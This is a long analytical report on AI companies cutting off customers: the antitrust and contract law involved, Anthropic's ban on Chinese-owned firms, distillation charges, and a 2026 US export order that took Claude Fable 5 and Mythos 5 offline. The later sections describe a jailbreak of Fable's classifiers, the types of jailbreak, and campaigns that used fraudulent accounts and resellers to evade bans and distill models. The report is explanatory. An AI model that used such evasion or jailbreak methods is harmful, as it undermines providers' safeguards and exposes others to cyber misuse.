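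OpenAI had better evidence for its fear of copying than Anthropic had in either of its cases, because Musk had made his admission under oath. But xAI had managed to distill OpenAI's models without owning Cursor, so a cutoff would have closed only one route. The safety argument applies much more to Astra than to the older models, which OpenAI was willing to supply for another 76 days. Rivalry was clearly a factor too, though that doesn't rule out good reasons for distrust. xAI sells competing models, and that spring Musk had lost a $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI when a jury found that he had filed too late.

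### When the law makes a company supply a competitor

None of the three customers appears to have sued. They would have had little chance of winning under US law, which generally lets a business choose its customers. The Supreme Court said in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that antitrust law imposes no general duty to help competitors. The Court reasoned that companies would invest less if they had to share the results, that judges would have to set prices and terms of supply, and that competitors forced to deal with each other might collude.

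Unlike the section Parler relied on, Section 2 of the Sherman Act applies to a company acting alone, but only if the company has monopoly power or comes dangerously close to it. Courts usually look for a market share well above half. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all sell models that can write code, and Windsurf and Cursor could both offer their users models from other suppliers. A court would therefore probably dismiss a Section 2 claim before considering the supplier's motives.

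The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The larger company ended the arrangement, then refused to sell its competitor lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because it had turned down profitable sales without a good business reason. In *Trinko*, the court described that case as at or near the outer limit of liability.

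The federal appeals court that covers California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, applied a strict version of this exception in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020). The exception applies only if the monopolist ended a voluntary and profitable relationship, already sells the product to similar customers, and had no conceivable purpose except to give up profit now in order to earn more later by excluding competition. Windsurf could easily have met the first two conditions. The third is almost impossible for any cut-off AI customer to meet, because the provider can nearly always point to a shortage of computing power or a risk of copying.

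European law favours the customer more, although it also requires market power. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant company to abuse its position, and the courts usually presume dominance at a market share of 50%. In *Commercial Solvents* (1974), a chemical company stopped selling a raw material to an Italian drug maker after deciding to make the drug itself. The European Court of Justice found this abusive. An AI company that supplies a coding tool and then launches its own is in a closely similar position, except that Commercial Solvents had almost no competitors in the raw material.

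The court set a harder test for newcomers in *Bronner* (1998), in which an Austrian publisher wanted a larger competitor's home-delivery network to carry its newspaper. Under that test, a refusal is abusive only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking, has no objective justification, and concerns something with no real substitute. The publisher lost because it could distribute its newspaper in other ways. Windsurf would have failed for the same reason, since it was able to offer its users Gemini instead, at a discount.

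A February 2025 ruling loosened the test for platforms. Google had kept an electric-car charging app made by the energy company Enel off Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The court held that if a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, refusing access can be abusive even if the outsider could survive without the platform. An AI company that sells API access to anyone with a credit card looks more like Google in that case than like the Austrian newspaper group. If one company came to dominate the supply of AI models in Europe, it would find a cutoff like Windsurf's much harder to defend. It could still justify a refusal on grounds such as security, and a record of distillation by the customer would help its case.

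The need to show market power is the main obstacle in both systems, and a provider's market power could change quickly. Some national laws already require less. German competition law can protect a company that depends on a supplier and has no adequate alternative, even if the supplier does not dominate the market. The EU's rules on switching cloud provider would not have helped Cursor, because they protect customers who leave a provider, not those a provider cuts off, as Constantin noted in August.

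### Whether the ban on competing would hold up in court

The contract clauses may be hard to enforce. Mark Lemley, a professor of intellectual property law at Stanford, and Peter Henderson, who studies AI and law at Princeton, doubted in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that courts would enforce many of the restrictions AI companies attach to their models. They observed that customers routinely broke such terms, but that AI companies had only suspended some accounts and had never sought damages or an injunction.

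Lemley and Henderson's argument starts from copyright. A company that licenses a film can set conditions because it owns the copyright, and anyone who copies the film without permission infringes it. US copyright protects only what a human author has created. Lemley and Henderson think copyright mostly does not cover model weights, which a training program produces, or a model's answers. If they are right, an AI company has no property right in the answers to license, and can rely only on the customer's promise to follow its terms.

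That promise may not hold up in court either. The federal Copyright Act overrides state laws that create rights equivalent to copyright, and some courts apply this to contracts. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a website that displays song lyrics, that Google had broken its terms by copying them. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that it was trying to use a contract to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law. A judge who followed that reasoning might also reject a claim by an AI company that forbids customers to train on answers it does not own. Other appeals courts have been more willing to enforce such contracts, so the question is open.

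Lemley and Henderson expect courts to be more willing to enforce bans on harmful uses, such as fraud, than bans on building a better model, which protect the company from competition rather than protecting the public. They accept that AI companies would lose a tool against misuse if courts struck down the companies' terms, but they would prefer legislatures to decide which uses are wrong.

In the companies' defense, Anthropic and OpenAI sell mostly to businesses, which can read a contract and choose another supplier. A company that could not stop distillation at all might sell only to customers it trusted or keep its best models to itself. A court might also treat the customer's promise as an ordinary term of sale, particularly in a negotiated contract like OpenAI's with Cursor.

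These doubts matter much less for a cutoff than for a lawsuit. An AI company has to persuade a judge that its clause is valid to win damages, but it can disable a customer's account without going to court, and the customer must then bring the case. Even if OpenAI had sued in 2025 and convinced a court that Anthropic's clause was void, Anthropic could still have ended its access with the standard 30 days' notice, so OpenAI might have gained only one more month.

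Once a competitor has copied a provider's answers, the competitor has the advantage. A cutoff stops new answers but does not recover old ones, and the competitor can keep using any model it has already trained on them. To stop that, the provider must go to court and rely on a clause that it may not be able to enforce.

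## Can an AI company keep out the customers it has banned?

OpenAI and Anthropic have also banned whole groups of customers because of where they are or who owns them. Anthropic knew whose access it was withdrawing when it cut off Windsurf, but to enforce a ban on every company with a Chinese owner, it must first work out which of its customers have one. In 2026 the press reported that large Chinese companies were still using Claude, and Anthropic accused several Chinese AI labs of training their own models on Claude's answers.

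### Bans by place and by owner

In June 2024, OpenAI offered its API in 188 countries and regions, but not in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, according to *US' OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China* (Shi, 2024). Developers there had been using the API anyway. On June 24, OpenAI emailed users that it would take further steps to block such traffic from July 9. BNN Bloomberg (2024) described this as enforcing an existing policy.

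The block also created work for customers with users in unsupported countries. One developer who received a warning tried to comply but had several API keys for different projects and could not tell which one carried the traffic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July*.

A ban based on location does not stop a Chinese company from signing up through a subsidiary in Singapore. On September 4, 2025, Anthropic tried to close this gap by banning companies controlled by owners in countries where it does not sell, wherever those companies operate. The ban includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North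 Korea* reports that the rule took effect immediately and covered owners in Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China.

Read literally, the rule covers Volvo Cars, a Swedish carmaker, because the Chinese group Geely owns most of its shares. It does not affect a Chinese engineer at a German-owned firm in Munich. A joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and a French company falls just outside the 50% test, but Anthropic could still ban it if it thought the Chinese side had control.

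Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, wherever they operate. It feared that these companies would use Claude to build products for the Chinese military. This argument applies whatever a company makes, so a toymaker loses access as well as an arms manufacturer. Anthropic also said that these companies could distill its models to improve their own and then compete with American firms, which is a commercial reason as well as a strategic one.

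An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the ban would cost the company sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That was a few percent of Anthropic's revenue, which was then running at more than $5 billion a year. According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), no American AI company had placed such limits on sales to Chinese-owned companies before.

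### Who still got in

Ten months later, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies were still using Claude. Ant Financial, which runs the payment service Alipay, had given employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). Anthropic had written its ownership rule to cover this kind of arrangement. Staff at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, also used Claude, and some Chinese companies got access through other companies' clouds or through intermediaries.

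Anthropic was tightening its controls by the time the report appeared in July 2026. It reportedly required identity checks, including government-issued ID, for accounts it considered suspicious (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*).

Anthropic had also reportedly put hidden code in Claude Code to spot users who were in China or had ties to a Chinese lab. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic described this as a March experiment aimed at account abuse, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, then banned its staff from using Claude Code, which implies that some of them had been using a product Anthropic refused to sell them. The experiment made sense as enforcement, but hidden checks in a tool that has access to customers' programs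 could make even permitted customers trust it less.

A more serious failure became public in September, when Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reported that Chinese military researchers had used Claude to write tools for suppressing Taiwan's air defences. Anthropic had introduced the ownership rule partly to prevent military use.

### The distillation charges

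Some banned users wanted to train AI models on Claude's answers. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it made the same accusation against operators linked to Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, in a letter to two US senators (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). In September, it gave a much higher figure for Alibaba (The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*).

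| Accused | Date of the charge | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | More than 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | More than 3.4 million | Included in the 24,000 |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | More than 13 million | Included in the 24,000 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | June 2026 | More than 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
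| Alibaba, May to July | September 2026 | More than 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding the figures could count some exchanges twice. Exchanges averaged about 640,000 a day in the first period and 1.6 million in the second. The traffic seems to have grown while Anthropic was complaining to Congress about it, although Anthropic may also have become better at detecting it.

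Anthropic said it had identified the three labs in its February report with "high confidence", using technical data and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same users. Outsiders cannot check this because the records are private. The charges gained some support on September 8, when the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models. The agencies have their own sources of intelligence but may also have relied on what the American companies told them.

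Even if every figure is right, the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a lab gained, because a few thousand well-chosen answers could be more useful than a million routine ones. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also noted that Anthropic's figures do not measure how much China's wider AI industry relies on distillation.

Alibaba had not responded when Reuters reported the June letter, but the Chinese government responded to later accusations. In July, after Americans accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build its new model, Kimi K3, China's Commerce Ministry rejected the idea that Chinese companies had done this. It also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries (CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). In September the ministry called the US agencies' accusations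 groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said the Americans were trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

The ministry has a point about double standards. Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and xAI, an American company, has admitted distilling OpenAI's models. But labs that make smaller versions of their own models do not need anyone's permission. Anthropic's complaint is that its competitors used thousands of fraudulent accounts to take answers it had refused to sell them, and defending distillation in general does not address that. At least one Chinese company seems to have seen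 a difference. In 2023, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

### What a provider can see

An AI company sees a customer's account, payment, network address and requests, but none of these shows who owns the customer. A company registered in Singapore with a Singapore bank account looks the same whether its shareholders are in Singapore or Hangzhou, unless the provider investigates. An investigation might take a lawyer several days if the chain of owners runs through several countries, which is worthwhile for a large contract but not for a $20-a-month subscription.

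Resellers make bans harder to enforce because the provider sees the reseller's accounts but not the people using the model through them. Anthropic said one such network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Cloud companies legitimately offer Claude to their own customers, but Anthropic then depends partly on their checks. Labs may also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considered this harder to stop than direct access. In that case, the lab has no account for the provider to close.

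Identity checks can make large operations much more expensive. If Anthropic required government ID for every account, anyone who wanted 25,000 accounts would need 25,000 convincing identities. They also give the provider a name to compare with sanctions lists and make it harder for a banned user to return under a new email address.

A passport does not show who employs its holder or who will read the answers. It does show nationality, but Anthropic's rule concerns who owns a company. Nationality did matter under the June 2026 order, which barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they needed controls to determine users' nationality. Checking everyone's passport would also burden millions of permitted users, some of whom have good reasons not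 to send one to an American company. Checking only suspicious accounts avoids most of that burden, but the provider must first spot them.

Anthropic also looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar requests aimed at one ability. In the first Alibaba campaign, the accounts averaged about 26 exchanges each per day, no more than one busy programmer might send. The pattern appears only when Anthropic compares many accounts, which it can do without knowing who owns them. This method is much better at finding distillation than at enforcing the ownership rule, because an engineer at Ant who uses Claude to fix a payment program sends the same kind of requests as an engineer at a bank in Ohio.

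### Data centres as gatekeepers

The American government has faced a similar problem with chips. Since 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. BIS confirmed this in May 2026 guidance, which Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes. But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a foreign data centre. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

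Similar logic applied to the use of AI models. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, as saying, "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model." Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies was therefore its own choice.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the exemption for rented chips on November 19, 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a "significant" volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. BIS decides each application on its merits and exempts the systems that online shops and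 social networks use to recommend products and posts.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is each chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with, summed over all the chips. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips of similar speed, which would have been well over it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an operator must combine the totals for data centres that it runs as a unified whole.

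The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after it has bought the chips. Operators that already served one when the rule appeared have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". They must examine who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. In January, BIS had similarly required Chinese importers of some chips to vet remote users, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

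A data-centre operator can make these checks more easily than an AI company can. At $2 per chip per hour, 760 chips would cost a customer about $13 million a year, and a customer spending that much is worth investigating. Intermediaries can still hide the real user, but the operator has fewer customers to check. It also has a strong reason to do more than the rules require, because an operator that cannot buy new chips may lose its business. Some operators will probably drop Chinese customers rather than apply for a licence.

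The rule mainly concerns rented computing power and does not clearly cover a Chinese company that sends questions to an American model. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that the spread of distillation could weaken the chip controls, because Chinese developers can draw on their American rivals' work. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips, so the controls still limit it. Both claims are plausible, because a lab that distills can skip some expensive research but still has to train and run the new model.

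### What banned customers use instead

Companies in China have domestic alternatives. When OpenAI announced its block in 2024, Alibaba and the Chinese AI company Zhipu quickly posted notices inviting developers to switch to their models. By the time of Anthropic's ownership ban, the choices included Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM. All four families include open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider.

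These models are good and improving quickly. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, said the model achieved world-class results on several benchmarks when it was released in July 2026. The best open-weight models trail the leading American ones by some months. That gap hardly matters to a company that sorts customer emails, but it can matter a great deal to programmers. ByteDance and Ant both develop their own AI models, yet their staff still went to some trouble to use Claude.

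A Chinese-owned company in Europe may have more options. When Anthropic introduced its ownership rule, such a company could still use another American provider. It could also run a Chinese model, but its own customers might object. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Osmonbekov in June 2026 that large companies, especially American ones, did not yet trust Chinese models.

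A lab that wants to learn from a stronger model has the most reason to keep evading the ban, because it cannot get the same benefit from a weaker Chinese model. If the lab succeeds and publishes the weights of the model it trains, other banned customers can download a better substitute.

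## What happened when a US order took two AI models offline?

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from accessing its two newest models and threatened penalties if it failed. The order was much stricter than Anthropic's own ban on Chinese-owned companies. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone, three days after their launch. They came back on July 1, after 19 days.

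### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it supplied the model only to selected members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets organisations repair their software before attackers find the flaws. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic warned that without such safeguards, Fable "could be misused to cause serious damage" (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

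Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable that week and found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, which Amazon promptly reported to Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

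Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but offering no details. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak. Officials described the export controls as a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

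The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic had taken both models offline by about 10 p.m. Customers had no warning before Anthropic's announcement that evening. Even by the government's account, little more than a day passed between Jassy's call and the shutdown.

### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that he did not order a general shutdown. Under US export rules, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. Giving controlled technology to such a person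 inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which is called a deemed export.

Blocking foreign network addresses would therefore not have been enough. The order covered a Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa, even one with an American address, employer and credit card. Even a passport check could go wrong, because the order allowed a French citizen with permanent US residence to use the models but not one on a work visa. Anthropic also had no direct contact with many of the people using the models, since a business customer can connect thousands of its staff or users through one API account.

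Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons for suspending everyone: the order took effect immediately, and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". With a month's notice, Anthropic might have asked business customers to certify who would use the models and asked individuals for documents. But it had less than an evening, and Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any failure. Shutting out Americans went further than the order required, but Anthropic had no quick way to avoid it.

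The government is unlikely to have minded this result, because officials had spent that day asking Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, without success. Under export control law, Commerce could claim authority over foreign users, but not over an American using an American model at home. Lutnick achieved the shutdown by issuing an order that covered every foreigner at once and took effect immediately.

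The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) noted that such a control could deny model access to some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### What the government feared

In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. He gave no evidence for this risk. Officials described two more specific worries to reporters, one about Fable's safeguards and one about who had access to Mythos.

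The worry about safeguards came from Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It tested other models on the same tasks and found that weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could write the demonstration code, including Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot that the US government could not have withdrawn. If these tests are right, an attacker without access to Fable could have got everything in Amazon's report from another model.

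Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Their support is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, since many of them may not have seen the report.

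Anthropic also argued that the jailbreak had not reached anything dangerous. The company had set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. Someone who gets past the classifiers may therefore reach only the harmless work inside that margin, such as routine checks for bugs. Anthropic placed Amazon's finding in this group, the mildest. A narrow but harmful jailbreak opens one dangerous ability, and a universal jailbreak, the most serious kind, opens a wide range of them. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable.

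The officials had a stronger case if they were worried about future jailbreaks. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because none had passed the bar that Mythos set. Anthropic thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. But the same risk existed before the launch, when the US government helped test Fable's safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, while Axios's source said only that it had not objected.

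*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House acted partly because it also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said that officials had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

The suspicion may have concerned a Glasswing member. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that the company was SK Telecom and that the White House had its access revoked days before the export controls. SK Telecom said there was "no basis" for linking it with China. Because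 Anthropic had already cut the company off, the suspicion cannot by itself explain an order that covered everyone from British government testers to Canadian programmers.

The Korean case may still have made US officials less willing to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, say it damaged trust between the company and US security officials, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch. If so, Amazon's report gave officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted. Sacks denied any connection with Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon.

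Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said it was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic wrote that the centre's researchers had tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which is awkward for the government if that is true.

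### What customers lost

Anthropic had released Fable to what it described as "hundreds of millions of people", who had been able to use it for only about three days. Anthropic's other models kept running, so a developer who had moved a program to Fable on the Wednesday could often switch back to Opus 4.8 by changing a setting.

Larger companies mostly had to find out where they were using Fable. Some systems switch automatically to a provider's newest model, so a company could have been using Fable without choosing to. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check model names, routing rules and fallback settings, and outside products that might be sending requests to Fable on their behalf. A bank or hospital might also have had to test the replacement before using it, or check that its contracts with its own customers allowed the change.

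Glasswing members lost Mythos 5, which was harder to replace. By Anthropic's account, no other model could find software flaws as well, so falling back on Opus 4.8 meant using a weaker tool. Anthropic had chosen these organisations because they would use Mythos to repair important software, but the government cut off their access to prevent cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

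Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to set the order aside. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order would have affected Legion even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans. Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), but it did not sue Anthropic. That was sensible because Anthropic's standard terms allow it to suspend a service that the law forbids.

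Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", and argued that a company cannot regain lost ground while AI advances so quickly. Parler had also told a judge that a shutdown threatened it with extinction, but Parler had lost its whole service. Legion had lost Fable, a three-day-old model, and still had the one it had presumably been using the week before. Its competitors had lost Fable too, so it is hard to see how they could have used it to get ahead. Legion's Canadian staff are a better argument, because if the government had let only Americans back in, the company would have had to work without part of its team or the best model.

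Nobody knew how long the shutdown would last, which made it harder for customers to decide whether to rebuild their products around another model. On June 18 Chris Cauri, an Anthropic executive, told reporters in Seoul that the company was very confident the models would be back "in the coming days", but it took almost two more weeks.

Nobody seems to have published a measure of how much money or work customers lost because of the shutdown. The closest thing is a forecast of Anthropic's own value by FutureSearch, which makes AI-related forecasts. While the ban was in force, FutureSearch estimated that the company would be worth about $627 billion after 90 days in a bad case. It raised that figure to about $720 billion once the government had lifted the ban. Its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These figures reflect one forecaster's view of investors and don't measure the effect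 on companies like Legion.

The episode shows that a provider can withdraw a leading AI model worldwide within hours. It is much weaker evidence of how much a withdrawal would harm customers, because little work depended on Fable yet and its predecessor was still available. A company that had built its products on a model for a year, and had nothing similar to go back to, would be far worse off.

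### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. The notice takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but had never used one to keep a product from every foreigner in the world.

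Lutnick relied on two powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the first as a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries.

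Lawyers' main doubt was whether anything had been exported, because customers received only Fable's answers and never the model itself. BIS's long-standing advice on cloud services supported this doubt. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover such access.

The rule on deemed exports has the same gap, because it covers only the "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a hosted model with an ordinary finished program. The rule lets a company give such a program to a foreigner in the United States, even though a skilled engineer could reverse-engineer it into something like the source code. Someone using Fable over the internet receives much less. Commerce could reply that foreign labs can distill a model,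 but the essay argues that access is not a release just because someone could laboriously extract the technology that way.

Rozenshtein thought the government's argument was plausible but narrower than it needed to be. Export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled. An answer that helped a foreigner build such a tool might therefore be an export, but most answers don't provide that kind of help. To justify blocking a German who wants help with a tax spreadsheet, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

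The military intelligence rule was also a poor fit for a worldwide ban, because it concerns particular countries, while the order covered even citizens of Canada and Britain. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for its concern, but said it was unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or use. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He also questioned whether it could survive a free speech challenge, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

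On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with a dozen questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the steps the 2018 law requires before the department controls an emerging technology, including a review by other departments and public notice. Kessler later answered that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences. That answer may be enough for the military intelligence rule, but it does not explain why Commerce could skip the steps attached to the other power it had cited.

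No court appears to have settled any of this. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the company had no ban left to overturn. When BIS moved in November to limit Chinese companies' use of rented computing power, it put the licence requirement on the chips, which avoided the question of whether remote access is an export.

### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to organisations on an approved list. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100. The letter granting permission also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For approved organisations, Anthropic therefore had to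 know only which organisation it was serving, not the nationality of each user. Lutnick could have used such a list on June 12, and American companies repairing their software might then have kept Mythos throughout.

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | Open to the public | Selected Glasswing members |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | Approved US organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
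| From July 1 | Open to the public again | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other members |

On June 30 Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, while customers who used it through AWS, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those companies to reconnect it.

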